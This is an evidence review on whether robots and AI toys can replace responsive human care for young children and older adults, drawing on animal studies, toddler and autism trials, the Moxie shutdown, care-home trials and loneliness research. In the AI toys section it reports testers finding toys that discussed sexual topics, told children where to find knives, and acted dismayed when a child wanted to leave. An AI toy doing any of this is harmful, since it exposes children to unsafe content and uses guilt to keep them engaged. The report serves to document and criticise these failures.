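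Quail chicks are a much easier case because they walk soon after hatching and follow whatever they first become attached to. Emmanuel de Margerie and colleagues in Rennes, France, raised chicks with a small heated robot. In a 2011 paper, they reported that chicks raised with a moving robot developed better spatial skills than those raised with a stationary one. Both groups had a robot, so the experiment tested the effect of its movement, not what the chicks lost by having no hen.

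The same laboratory later housed chicks in pairs, each pair with one robot. Chicks that met the robot first were more attached to it than chicks that met another chick first, and they gave more distress calls when the researchers took it away.

### From object to companion

The monkey experiments fall into a rough order.

| Companion | What the infants gained | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
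| Wire mother | Normal weight gain | Any sign of comfort when frightened |
| Stationary cloth mother | Comfort and a secure base | Normal social and sexual behaviour; many rocked |
| Moving cloth mother | Little or no habitual rocking | Males kept to themselves at first in adolescence; self-sucking was as common |
| Dog | More curiosity, consistent problem-solving and better social skills than with inanimate substitutes | A way to learn from other monkeys |
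| Other young monkeys | Play and social practice | High rank in adulthood |

The order comes from separate comparisons made over several decades, and no experiment covered all five rows. The steps also differ in kind, since replacing wire with cloth changed the mother's texture, while using a dog instead changed almost everything. Even so, each step up helped with something, and artificial mothers were better at comforting a frightened infant than at preparing it to live with others. People therefore cite Harlow both to oppose artificial care and to argue that a robot is better than no carer.

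It is unclear where a talking toy belongs in the table. It responds far more flexibly than Brunelli's cylinder, but it initiates less than a dog does, and most such toys do not move around or hold a child.

### Problems with applying this to children

Infant monkeys can cling from birth and mature faster than human babies, which is one reason Harlow used them. They do not learn to talk, so these experiments provide no evidence about the language a child might learn from a machine. The American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Maternal Deprivation Report* argues that many of the findings do not carry over even from rhesus monkeys to pigtail monkeys, let alone to humans. The Society opposes animal experiments, but its objection is a good one against precise claims, such as converting 90 monkey days into six human months. It is weaker against the broad finding that feeding is not enough, because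 the studies of institutions support the same conclusion.

Harlow's samples were also tiny. His best-known result comes from eight animals, and his secure-base test from four. The preference for cloth was so large that the sample size hardly matters there, but detecting smaller effects, or ruling them out, takes more animals.

The critique also claims that the research had "little theoretical payoff", since clinicians already knew that early deprivation was harmful. This understates the value of the cloth-mother experiments, which seriously weakened the feeding theory. The objection is stronger against the later isolation experiments, some of which were meant to produce disturbed animals. When John Bowlby toured the laboratory and saw monkeys rocking alone in their cages, he reportedly told Harlow, "You do not have to produce psychopathology—you already have it!" The biologist Robert Hinde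 later said that he had told Harlow this himself. *John Bowlby and ethology* (van der Horst, 2009) reports that Hinde also recalled being "appalled" by a room full of infants making distress calls.

Researchers could not easily repeat this work today. *Longitudinal effects of early psychosocial deprivation on macaque executive function*, a 2023 study of 21 monkeys, notes that rules now largely prohibit separating infants from their mothers for research. The study's ten motherless monkeys came from an American centre that was closing, and the team took them in partly because they would otherwise have been killed for medical research.

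## What have robots and AI toys been shown to do for young children?

Research with children has been limited to putting robots in a nursery for an hour at a time, short laboratory experiments, and studies of families with robots or talking toys at home. In all of these studies, people still did nearly all of the caring, so the results are about robots and toys as a supplement to human care.

### A robot in a toddler classroom

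In March 2005, researchers introduced QRIO, a 23-inch humanoid robot prototype from Sony, to a classroom at a childcare centre in San Diego. *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007) describes 45 sessions over five months, averaging 50 minutes each. The class had about 12 children aged 10 to 24 months, although the paper also gives the range as 18 to 24 months. A teacher was always in the room, and the children could leave for another room or the playground whenever they liked.

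QRIO ran mostly on its own software, but an operator sent it a short instruction about every two minutes, such as which way to walk or when to dance. At first it did not seem responsive to the children, because when the operator told it to wave at a child, the child had gone by the time it waved. From session 11, the researchers had it giggle immediately whenever someone touched its head. This response started many of the later interactions.

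Students who did not know the purpose of the study watched 15 of the sessions on video and used a dial to rate how good the interaction looked. Their ratings rose over the first 27 sessions. The researchers then made the robot predictable for 15 sessions, and the ratings fell sharply. In six of those sessions, it danced to the same song 20 times in a row. In three of the six, the dance responded to movement in front of its cameras, but this made no significant difference, so a responsive robot could still bore toddlers if it was repetitive. The ratings recovered when the robot's full range of behaviour returned.

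Tanaka and colleagues concluded that long-term bonding had occurred. They based this on the rising ratings and on three kinds of behaviour:

- By the end, the children touched QRIO mostly on the arms and hands, which is also where they touched each other on purpose.
- They hugged QRIO more than a lifeless toy robot that looked like it. They never hugged a teddy bear that had been popular with children of this age in earlier observations.
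- When QRIO's battery ran low and it lay down, they put a blanket over it and said "night-night".

The evidence from touching is weaker than it sounds. The researchers took their pattern of touch between toddlers from only two sessions, and their percentages are consistent with as few as 17 touches in total. The operator also did the main coding of touches, though an independent coder largely agreed with him. Some of the children's gentleness came from their teachers, who taught them to be careful with the robot even though the researchers had said this was unnecessary.

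More importantly, none of these behaviours tests attachment. The researchers did not record whether a hurt or frightened child went to QRIO or to a teacher, whether children used it as a secure base, or how they reacted when it left for good. Attachment involves seeking care, but in the blanket game the child was looking after the robot. Tanaka and colleagues describe the children as treating QRIO like a peer, and one-year-olds do not usually rely on each other for comfort.

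A yes-or-no definition of attachment may be too simple for such cases. *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (Rabb, Law and colleagues, 2021) proposes a spectrum from weak to strong attachment and places people's bonds with robots on it. How strong a bond can become depends partly on what the attachment figure can do. I would put the toddlers' fondness for QRIO towards the weak end of this spectrum. Harlow's monkeys showed a stronger attachment to their cloth mothers, which they clung to when afraid.

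### Learning from machines that respond

Laboratory experiments give better evidence on learning than on bonds. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of children aged 2 to 35 months. Babies aged two to five months paid more attention to a robot when it moved, but only those aged six to eight months copied its movements and learned that its behaviour depended on what they did.

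A robot's responsiveness also affected how children interacted with it. Children aged 9 to 17 months were more likely to treat a robot as a social being after watching it respond to a person. Two-year-olds talking with a toy robot stayed on a subject longer when its replies were relevant.

Children still learned more readily from people in several of these experiments. One-year-olds followed both a robot's gaze and a person's, but expected to find an object there only when a person was looking. Toddlers imitated what a robot did with objects, but imitated people more often. In one experiment, toddlers who watched a video of a person demonstrating an action were no better at copying it when the video was shown on a robot that behaved sociably.

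Preschoolers can learn facts from a robot. *Language Development in the Digital Age* describes an experiment by Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues in which two robots gave children aged three to five information about unfamiliar animals. The children remembered what they heard and paid more attention to the robot whose non-verbal behaviour responded more closely to theirs.

Ying Xu and colleagues tested a conversational agent, a program that talks with its user, against an adult. They read a story to 117 children aged three to six. Either the adult or the agent asked some of the children questions during the story and responded to their answers, while the other children only listened. Talking about the story improved the children's understanding of it, and the agent helped about as much as the adult.

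That result fits the earlier experiment in which toddlers learned verbs over a live video call but not from a recording. A machine can apparently be responsive enough to teach a short lesson with a clear subject. This doesn't show that a child could learn to talk mainly from a machine. Most of the experiments that Flatebø and colleagues reviewed took place in laboratories, few compared the robot with a person or another kind of object, and only one observed children with a robot over a long period.

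*Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a review of experiments, links a robot's responsiveness to how close children feel to it and how much they trust it. Such closeness and trust might make a child more willing to practise reading with a robot, but also to take its bad advice.

### Does a robot calm a stressed child?

Hospitals are one of the more promising places to use robots with children. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review in which robots mostly played a supporting role, as something to hug or as a distraction during a medical procedure. Distraction can be very useful when a child needs an injection, but a cartoon can also provide it.

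In a 2018 experiment, Molly Crossman and colleagues gave 87 children aged six to nine a mildly stressful task and then let some of them play with Paro, a robotic seal. Playing with the seal improved the children's positive mood, but it did not reduce their anxiety more than the comparison conditions did. A short session with an unfamiliar robot may be a poor test of whether robots can calm children, since Harlow's cloth mother calmed only the infant monkeys that already knew it.

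### The robot that went into a cupboard

For the trial in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 autistic children aged five to nine whose families had owned a Qrobot for no more than three months. Qrobot is a penguin-shaped desktop robot with a small screen and a head that turns. It holds spoken conversations, tells stories and runs quizzes, including some about naming emotions.

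The researchers randomly assigned 20 children to keep the robot and 20 to have it put away, out of sight and reach, for eight weeks. This withdrawal test can show whether children use what they practised with a robot when only people are around. At the end, the team had usable data for 19 children who kept the robot and 18 whose robot was put away.

| Average score, at the start and after eight weeks | Kept the robot | Robot removed |
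|---|---|---|
| Social motivation, rated by a guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy, rated by a guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Recognising emotions from pictures of eyes, out of 28 | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Anxiety, rated by a guardian (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Anxiety and depression, rated by the child (lower is better) | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 |

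The children who kept the robot became less anxious, a benefit because anxiety is common in this group. One guardian said a boy who used to scream for over half an hour now calmed down in about 20 minutes. But the children who lost the robot improved on all three measures of how they related to people, while those who kept it stayed about the same or got worse.

Guardians reported that after two weeks without the robot, one boy began bringing his mother picture books and asking her to read. A girl fetched her own blanket, covered her mother with it and told her to rest. Guardians of children who kept the robot reported that one child took it into a corner when guests visited. Another could answer its questions about emotions correctly, but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

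Losing the robot did not seem to cause lasting distress. Guardians often described a period of adjustment. One said the child asked a few times where the robot was and got used to its absence after about a week.

Meng and colleagues suggest that the robot was a "comfort trap". Unlike people, it was predictable, always available and undemanding, so it calmed the children but gave them less reason to practise dealing with others. The study did not test this explanation directly, and the children may have improved simply because adults did more with them. Eleven of the 18 guardians in the withdrawal group reported doing more activities with the child once the robot had gone, such as reading or playing outside. Nine mentioned more television or tablet use, and in busier households screens might have replaced the robot instead.

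Either explanation would be a reason to worry about displacement, but the trial did not record how long the children spent with the robot or with their families.

The guardians also knew which group they were in, and the same guardian rated a child's motivation, empathy and anxiety. Those who had put the robot away may have been looking for improvement. The eye-picture test, which is harder for a hopeful parent to influence, also favoured the withdrawal group. Children in that group had a longer recorded history of autism, averaging 21 months against 15, but adjusting for this did not change the main results.

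I am cautious about these results because the differences are so large. The groups ended up more than one standard deviation apart on the eye-picture test after one group had spent only eight weeks without the talking penguin robot. It is also odd that the children who carried on as before lost five points in social motivation. The robot may have been making them steadily less interested in people, or their guardians may have filled in the questionnaire differently the second time.

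The trial had no group of children who had never owned a robot, and it did not follow the children after the eight weeks. The trial is good evidence that a child can enjoy a robot and be calmer with it without becoming more sociable. The evidence that the robot held children back is weaker, and it comes from school-age autistic children, so it may not apply to toddlers or children who are not autistic.

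### AI toys

Conversational toys are much newer, and research on them has barely begun. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* covers only seven studies of generative AI toys for children aged five and under. The studies dealt with toy design, users' experiences and teaching children about AI, and provided little or no evidence about effects on development or mental health.

The best-known tests of AI toys are about unsafe content. In November 2025 the American consumer group US PIRG reported that some toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth or give advice on where to find matches and knives, and that FoloToy's Kumma did both. The testers were adults looking for failures, so the results show what a toy could say but not how often a child would hear it.

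A manufacturer could fix all of those problems and still have a toy that is bad at comforting a child. US PIRG's other finding is more relevant to relationships. Some toys acted dismayed when the user wanted to leave, whereas a sensitive carer lets a child wander off to do something else.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, at London children's centres, and then interviewed each child and a parent. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, some children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, pointed out that this might just be imagination, and children do say such things to ordinary teddy bears.

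The toy was much worse at understanding the children. When a three-year-old told it "I'm sad", it misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. This reply was contingent on the child's speech but not sensitive to the child's feelings. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, the toy said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It also mistook parents' voices for the child's and sometimes ignored interruptions, which visibly frustrated several children.

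When a five-year-old told the toy "I love you", it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". A safety filter probably caused this reply. If so, making a toy's content safer can make its emotional responses worse, and testers need to check both.

Goodacre mainly worried that children might take their feelings to the toy instead of to an adult, and then get no comfort from either. The study did not test whether this happens over time. It also did not compare the toy with an ordinary toy or with a tired parent, who may also miss what a three-year-old means. Better speech recognition could soon remove some of these mistakes. But mishearing does not explain the toy's response to the imaginary present, because it had evidently recognized the word but did not continue the pretend play.

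### When Moxie shut down

A robot does not resign or go on holiday, so in principle it could provide better continuity than the carers in the St. Petersburg baby homes did. The robot Moxie shows how that continuity can fail. It was about a foot tall, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. Its maker, Embodied, sold it as a way for children to practise social skills such as taking turns and managing emotions. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reached tens of thousands of American families.

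Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Its robot Moxie depended on the company's servers, so families faced losing it. The company sent parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and videos soon appeared online of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save the robot.

Grief at a loss is one sign of attachment, and these videos are the most direct evidence that some children had more than a passing interest in a machine. They don't show how common this was, because Yang and colleagues found only 11 different videos about the shutdown, and parents are more likely to post a video of a child crying than of a child who doesn't mind. It also isn't clear how much of the distress came from losing Moxie and how much from the idea that a friend was dying.

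Yang and colleagues showed clips of the distressed children to 72 American adults. The adults most often held the company responsible, though they also blamed parents, developers and the government. They were almost evenly split over whether someone should have to keep such a service running. A common suggestion was to design robots that keep some basic functions without the company's servers. Embodied offered a project called OpenMoxie to keep the robots working, but Yang and colleagues considered it too technical and too late for most families.

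Other families have kept their robots. Yang and colleagues mention a four-year study of 19 families with robots that helped children read. Eighteen kept the robot after the children had outgrown it, and some went on charging it and gave it a place in the house.

The children who lost Moxie seem to have taken it much harder than the children whose Qrobot was put in a cupboard. The Qrobot families had owned their robot for only a few months, had advice on how to respond if the child was upset, and could have the robot back at the end. Preparation may soften the loss of a robot, as it softens a move between foster homes.

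### How current machines score

Current machines supply some of the features that young children depend on much better than others. The ratings below are my own judgement.

| Feature | How well current machines supply it | Direct evidence from children |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency | Well in short exchanges | Babies of six to eight months learned from a responsive robot, but Gabbo sometimes ignored interruptions |
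| Sensitivity | Poorly | Gabbo answered sadness with cheerfulness and could not join in pretend play |
| Continuity | Well until the product fails or the company closes | Eighteen of 19 families kept a reading robot, but the Moxie service ended for everyone |
| Selective bonds | Partly, for some children | Toddlers hugged QRIO and some children grieved for Moxie, but nobody tested either robot as a secure base |
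| Predictability | Well for routines, less well for comfort | Children who kept Qrobot became less anxious, but toddlers lost interest in QRIO when it became repetitive |
| A familiar carer at night | Unknown | None of these studies tested it |
| Commitment | Not at all; it has to come from the owner or the company | Embodied closed while children were still using Moxie |
| Live interaction for language | Partly | Machines helped with conversation and stories, but there is no good evidence on learning a first language from one |
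| Touch | Poorly | Children hug robots and toys, but most of the infant studies involved no physical contact |

People also looked after all of these children, so the scores can't show what would happen if a machine alone cared for them. QRIO spent a total of about 38 hours in the classroom, and the children could come and go. A baby in the sole care of a robot would pass that total within a week. No study covers machines caring for infants for long hours every day.

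## What does unresponsive care do to older adults?

Unlike a baby in an orphanage, a woman who moves into a care home at 85 already knows how to talk, make friends and trust people. But if unresponsive care gives her few chances to do so, she may become depressed or agitated, stop doing things for herself, or die sooner.

Harm from unresponsive care is harder to detect in older adults than in children. When a healthy toddler stops learning words, something is clearly wrong, but most people in care homes are getting worse anyway. In the largest trial described below, about a quarter of the residents died within nine months. Researchers therefore need a good comparison group to show that residents declined faster than they would have with better care.

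Older adults also have settled preferences about company. The psychologist Laura Carstensen has argued that people who expect to have less time left tend to drop casual acquaintances and keep the few people they care about most. A resident who skips the sing-along to read in her room may be doing what she wants. It is harder to tell whether a resident is sitting alone by choice when dementia prevents him from explaining why.

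### Three mental hospitals

Some of the earliest evidence that a poor social environment harms adults came from psychiatric patients, many of them not yet old. In 1960, the psychiatrist John Wing and the sociologist George Brown surveyed long-stay patients with schizophrenia at three British mental hospitals. They recorded what patients owned, how much contact they had with the outside world and how long they spent doing nothing each day. Patients in the poorest social environments tended to have the most severe "clinical poverty". *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on* (Curson, Pantelis and colleagues, 1992) defines this as blunted emotion, sparse speech and social withdrawal.

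The link could run the other way, because nurses may stop talking to a patient who never answers. *Changes in patients and environment, 1960–1964* (Wing, 1970) reports that Wing and Brown therefore re-interviewed everyone still in the hospitals exactly four years later. They predicted that withdrawal, flat emotion and lack of speech would improve most in patients whose surroundings had improved, whatever drugs they were taking. A different person counted the patients' possessions each time, and the researchers did not look at their old notes, so earlier impressions probably had little influence on the new ratings.

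Conditions improved at all three hospitals during the 1960s, and some of the patients improved too. Wing and Brown found that clinical improvement was most closely associated with a fall in the time patients spent doing nothing. In the concluding chapter of their book, *Institutionalism and schizophrenia* (Wing, 1970), they attribute "a substantial proportion, though by no means all" of the patients' disability to their environment. Curson and colleagues summarise the same results more cautiously, as a weak causal relationship in some patients.

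They also used Wing and Brown's measures at a fourth hospital in 1990. Four-fifths of its patients did nothing for more than five hours a day. They were idler than patients in the worst of Wing and Brown's hospitals, although the fourth hospital had many more nurses per patient. Yet they were no more severely ill than the patients of 1960, and the link between a poor environment and clinical poverty was much weaker.

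This counts against a large effect of the environment. But by 1990 British hospitals had moved many of their more able patients into the community, and those who remained may have been the people whose illness depended least on their surroundings. Wing and Brown's study is also better evidence that empty days are bad for adults than that adults need responsive people, because a workshop or a garden could also fill the day.

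### A houseplant and a corrected statistic

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) tested whether nursing-home residents were deteriorating partly because staff made every decision for them. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin picked two floors with similar residents in a home in Hamden, Connecticut, and randomly assigned each floor a different treatment.

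The home's administrator gave residents on the fourth floor a talk about their responsibility for themselves. These residents could make more of their own choices, such as which night to watch a film, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and nurses watered the plants. The experiment varied how much control residents had, without adding human company on either floor.

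Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert, took part in more activities and reported greater well-being. Nurses judged that 93 per cent of them had improved overall, and that 71 per cent of the second-floor residents had got worse. Such a decline in three weeks is surprising in people who were supposed to be receiving ordinary care. The second-floor talk may have discouraged them, in which case some of the difference came from harming the second-floor residents rather than helping those on the fourth.

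The follow-up made the experiment famous. After 18 months, Rodin and Langer reported that 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents (15 per cent) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30 per cent). But they had miscalculated the statistical test. Green (2014), a psychologist, looked up their published correction, which lowered the z-score from 3.14 to 1.74. The z-score measures how far a result lies from what chance would usually produce. If the treatment had no effect, a gap this large would turn up in about one in 12 experiments, rather than the roughly one in 600 implied by the original score.

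A study of 91 people could easily miss a real effect on mortality, so Hall goes too far in *Hotels and houseplants* by concluding that there was none. But even the corrected figure probably overstates the evidence for an effect, because it treats the residents as 91 independent cases when the researchers randomised only two floors. Hall points out that one floor may have had fitter residents, more sunshine or kinder staff, and Langer and Rodin would have mistaken the effects of such differences for an effect of the plants.

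### Visits that stopped

Richard Schulz published an experiment in 1976 that did add company. He divided 40 residents of a retirement home in North Carolina into four groups and arranged for university students to visit three of them over about two months:

- Residents in one group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted.
- Another group had no say, but knew in advance when the student would come.
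- A third group had visits without warning.
- The fourth group had no visits.

Schulz matched the number and length of visits across the three visited groups, so the groups differed in control and predictability but not in the amount of company.

The residents who chose their visits and those who only knew when to expect them did about equally well, and both groups were healthier, more active and in better spirits than the others. Residents whose visitors came unannounced did no better on these measures than those with no visitors. With about ten people in each group, Schulz could have missed a modest benefit from surprise visits, but the pattern suggests that much of a visit's value comes from being able to look forward to it.

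The visits ended with the experiment. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months later and reported in 1978 that no benefit remained. The residents who had gained most had declined steeply in health and enthusiasm for life, while the other two groups had stayed about the same.

Schulz and Hanusa thought that the visits had raised expectations which the residents could not meet once the students had gone. Langer and Rodin had encouraged residents to see themselves as capable of making decisions, a view they could keep after the study ended, whereas Schulz's residents depended on the study for their pleasant, predictable visits. The explanation is plausible, but the groups were so small that a few serious illnesses could have caused much of the decline. The follow-up is still an early example of a withdrawal test, and its results are worrying for anyone planning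 to give lonely people a visitor or a robot for the length of a grant.

### An hour a week in British care homes

Later trials are much larger. The psychiatrist Clive Ballard and colleagues developed WHELD, a programme for people with dementia in British care homes, and first tested its parts in a trial of 16 homes and 277 residents (design described in Orrell, 2016). Staff in every home learned person-centred care, which fits care to the resident's own history, abilities and wishes. The researchers then randomly assigned homes to different combinations of three additions: a review of antipsychotic drugs, an exercise programme, and planned social activities meant to give each resident at least an hour of company a week.

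This design is unusually useful because it varied social interaction separately. Social interaction did not reduce agitation, although the researchers had predicted it would. Its benefit appeared in combination with the drug review, which halved antipsychotic use. In homes that reviewed drugs without adding social activities, residents' psychiatric symptoms worsened by about seven points more than in homes that did neither. In homes that did both, symptoms hardly changed. Company seems to have eased distress that the drugs had been suppressing.

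The most striking result was that residents' odds of dying were about a quarter as high in homes with both the drug review and the social activities as in homes with neither. But this was a secondary outcome, and there were only four homes in each group, so one home with unusually frail residents could have changed the result a great deal.

In *Impact of person-centred care training and person-centred activities on quality of life*, Ballard, Corbett and colleagues (2018) then compared a combined version of the programme with usual care in 69 nursing homes with 847 residents. Two staff members from each home in the programme trained for one day a month for four months and passed on what they learned. These homes aimed to give each resident an hour a week of activities suited to that person.

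| Change over nine months | Homes with the programme | Usual care | Advantage of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life (31 to 124, higher is better) | +4.8 | +2.2 | 2.5 points |
| Agitation (lower is better) | −4.1 | +0.1 | 4.3 points |
| All psychiatric symptoms (lower is better) | −2.6 | +1.9 | 4.6 points |

The benefits in the table are statistically significant but small. The effect on quality of life was about a quarter of a standard deviation, slightly below the 0.3 that Ballard and colleagues had taken as the smallest worthwhile benefit when planning the trial. The programme reduced agitation about as much as antipsychotic drugs do, without their risk of strokes. It did not improve mood, pain or unmet needs.

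Staff behaviour changed more than residents' quality of life did. Observers found that the share of positive interactions between staff and residents rose by about 20 per cent more in homes with the programme than in those without it. Quality of life clearly improved only among people with moderately severe dementia. Residents with severe dementia showed no improvement, perhaps because, as Ballard and colleagues note, most of the activities relied on talking.

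Staff also answered the quality-of-life questions on the residents' behalf. The interviewers did not know which homes had the programme and avoided questioning the staff who led it, but the staff they did question presumably knew whether their home had it. Those staff may have seen residents more favourably after being taught to take an interest in them.

The larger trial did not confirm the effect on survival. Ballard and colleagues put the risk of death in the programme's homes at 1.08 times that in the others, a difference well within the range of chance. Their list of serious adverse events includes 122 deaths among 404 residents in the programme's homes and 103 among 443 in the others, which would make the ratio about 1.3. They do not reconcile the two figures, but neither is evidence that the programme saved lives.

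The larger trial does not quite refute the earlier result, because it failed to reduce antipsychotic use and so never repeated the combination that had seemed to work. Ballard and colleagues say this was partly because fewer than 10 per cent of residents were taking these drugs at the start. But their own counts, 78 of 443 and 75 of 404, come to about 18 per cent in each group, much the same as in the earlier trial. A more likely reason is that doctors got less training this time. An hour a week of company may therefore help people through a reduction in medication, but there is no good evidence that it extends life by itself.

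### The visiting bans of 2020

In March 2020, care homes in many countries suddenly barred visitors to keep out COVID-19. Residents lost contact with their families regardless of how ill, difficult or unpopular they were, which removes the usual problem with comparing people who have visitors and people who don't. But much else changed in the same weeks. Residents caught the virus, staff fell ill, and many homes stopped communal meals and kept people in their rooms.

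Henriëtte van der Roest and colleagues surveyed Dutch care-home residents, relatives and staff six to ten weeks into a national ban on visits. They reported widespread loneliness and depression among residents, and worsening mood and behaviour. Residents without cognitive impairment seemed to suffer most, perhaps because they best understood what they were missing. However, the researchers had no measurements from before the ban, and the unhappiest families may have been the most likely to reply.

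Michael Levere, Patricia Rowan and Andrea Wysocki compared routine assessments of nursing home residents in Connecticut from before and during the pandemic. The share of residents with depressive symptoms rose by six percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The share with substantial unplanned weight loss also rose by six points, from a much lower level of about 4 per cent. Infection explains only part of the increase in weight loss, since in a typical week about 7.5 per cent of residents who had not caught COVID-19 had lost weight in this way, compared with about 10 per cent of those who had.

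Loneliness may not explain the rest, however. Relatives often help residents to eat, so the ban removed practical help as well as affection, just when staff were off sick. A man who needs 40 minutes and some coaxing to finish lunch could lose weight simply because nobody had the time, which would be a failure of material care as well as a loss of company.

The effects of isolation are easier to separate from those of infection in places that banned visits but had few cases. Caitlin McArthur and colleagues followed 765 residents of seven homes in New Brunswick, Canada, where there was very little COVID-19 in early 2020. Depression, delirium and behavioural problems were already becoming more common in the homes, and the lockdown did not significantly speed up the increase. The study covered only the first few months, and seven homes may be too few to detect a moderate effect, but it suggests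 that infection and disruption caused some of the harm that people blamed on isolation.

Christopher Cronin and William Evans found contrary evidence in American nursing homes. Homes with the best official quality ratings had fewer COVID-19 deaths than the worst-rated homes but more deaths from other causes, and by April 2021 they had more deaths overall. Cronin and Evans suspected that stricter isolation had protected residents from the virus but harmed their health in other ways. The best-rated homes may also have kept very frail people alive through the outbreaks who then died of something else soon afterwards, but that could not easily explain the higher total.

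The visiting bans are good evidence that many residents were miserable without their families, but weaker evidence that missing contact alone made them physically ill. When 26 Dutch homes let visitors back in during May 2020, Hilde Verbeek and colleagues found that staff welcomed the effect on residents' well-being, and none of the homes reported new infections in the first weeks. Cases were falling across the country by then, which may be a large part of why the homes reported no new infections.

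### Isolation, loneliness and death

Much larger studies have followed people living in the community. Fan Wang and colleagues (2023) combined 90 of them, covering about 2.2 million adults. The death rate was about 32 per cent higher among socially isolated people than among others, and about 14 per cent higher among lonely people. A 2025 meta-analysis by Nakou and colleagues, limited to older adults, found similar increases of 35 per cent for isolation and 14 per cent for loneliness, and an increase of 21 per cent for living alone.

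If 10 in every 100 well-connected people died over some period, roughly 13 in every 100 isolated people would. These studies cannot show that regular company would prevent the three extra deaths, because something else may cause both the isolation and the death. A man with heart failure, for example, may give up his bowls club because he is breathless and then die of heart failure. Poverty, smoking and depression can also make people both more isolated and more likely to die.

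Researchers try to adjust for such differences statistically, and the results depend heavily on how many factors they adjust for. Marko Elovainio and colleagues (2017) analysed about 467,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. When they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and chronic disease, isolated people had a death rate 73 per cent higher than others, and lonely people had one 38 per cent higher. When they also adjusted for income, habits, depression and general health, the excess fell to 26 per cent for isolation and disappeared for loneliness.

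The smaller figures may be too low. If loneliness leads a widow to drink more, adjusting for drinking hides some of the harm loneliness did. But if poor health made her lonely, leaving health out exaggerates the harm. Nobody can calculate how many deaths visits would prevent without knowing whether the loneliness came before the drinking or poor health.

These figures are also hard to apply to care homes. Researchers usually measure isolation by asking whether people live alone, see friends and relatives, or belong to groups. Those questions can miss the isolation of a care-home resident who sees 20 people a day, all of them in a hurry, and hardly knows any of them.

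### What older adults seem to need

Control has the most experimental support, although the experiments are small and old. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* adds to the evidence from Langer and Rodin's study and Schulz's. Researchers gave 14 residents a talk about choice and responsibility and real opportunities to exercise them. Those residents felt more competent and had higher self-esteem than 14 others, who heard about the home's commitment to looking after them. Control also includes being able to refuse company, so a carer who insists on cheerful conversation may take some of it away.

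Being known means that carers are familiar with a resident's history, habits and tastes. *Key Intervention Categories to Provide Person-Centered Dementia Care*, a systematic review, includes an Australian trial by Lynn Chenoweth and colleagues with 289 residents. Staff in some homes had two days of training in person-centred care, built around a review of residents' life histories. Their residents became less agitated than those receiving usual care. The WHELD activities also drew on residents' interests and abilities. Neither trial separated the effect of knowing residents from that of the extra attention that came with it, but staff would probably need to know about a retired bus driver's work to choose activities he would enjoy.

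There is weaker evidence for the importance of reciprocity, or being able to give as well as receive. Stephanie Brown and colleagues (2003) followed 423 older married couples for five years and found that people who gave more help and emotional support to others were less likely to die. Receiving support was not linked to lower mortality. The researchers adjusted for health, but people who can help others are probably fitter in ways that a questionnaire misses. Langer and Rodin's residents also had a plant to look after, but they were given several other choices at the same time, so the benefits can't be attributed to the plant alone.

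Continued contact matters, at least for how people feel. In a randomised trial during the pandemic, Maninder Kahlon and colleagues arranged for young volunteers to telephone adults in Texas, most of them over 65, who were receiving delivered meals. The volunteers had learned to listen and let the other person choose the subject. They called daily at first, then as often as each person wanted, within limits. After four weeks, the people who got calls were less lonely, depressed and anxious than those who got none. Kahlon and colleagues did not report how the recipients felt after the calls stopped, which is when Schulz's residents began to lose their gains.

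## Do companion robots make up for missing human contact in old age?

Older people who get a companion robot usually report feeling less lonely than before, or less lonely than people who got nothing. These comparisons can't separate the robot's effect from the effect of everything that comes with it, including the visits to set it up. A comparison with a plush toy can show what the machinery adds, but only a comparison with human company could show whether a robot makes up for missing people. Researchers have rarely made that comparison.

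### Compared with no robot

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, pooled 19 studies with 1,083 participants. The devices included robot dogs and cats, humanoids, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and Paro, the robotic seal from the experiment with stressed children. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.59 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from 0.26 to 0.92. If the robots caused all of that drop, the average user would be less lonely than about 72 per cent of similar people without one.

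Much of the drop in loneliness may not be due to the robots. In 11 of the studies, with 673 participants, everyone got a device and the researchers only compared loneliness before and after. People may volunteer for such a study when they feel at their worst, and some would have felt better a month later anyway.

Studies without a control group should therefore overstate the robots' benefit, but they found a smaller effect (0.40) than the eight studies with one (0.88). Mehrabi and Ghezelbash think the more rigorous studies were better at detecting the benefit. It seems more likely that the controlled studies were too small and inconsistent for their average to be reliable. The estimated spread in their true effects was so wide that a robot would not reduce loneliness, or would make it worse, in roughly one setting in five. One 36-person study of a robotic cat in a Turkish hospital found an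 effect far above the average.

That study is also the only basis for the finding that robots work especially well in Turkey. The similar finding for Japan comes from six nursing-home residents with a robot dog.

The pattern of results also suggested that some small studies with disappointing findings were never published. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash reply that lopsided results are to be expected, since a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. This could explain why few studies found harm, but not why few small studies found no effect.

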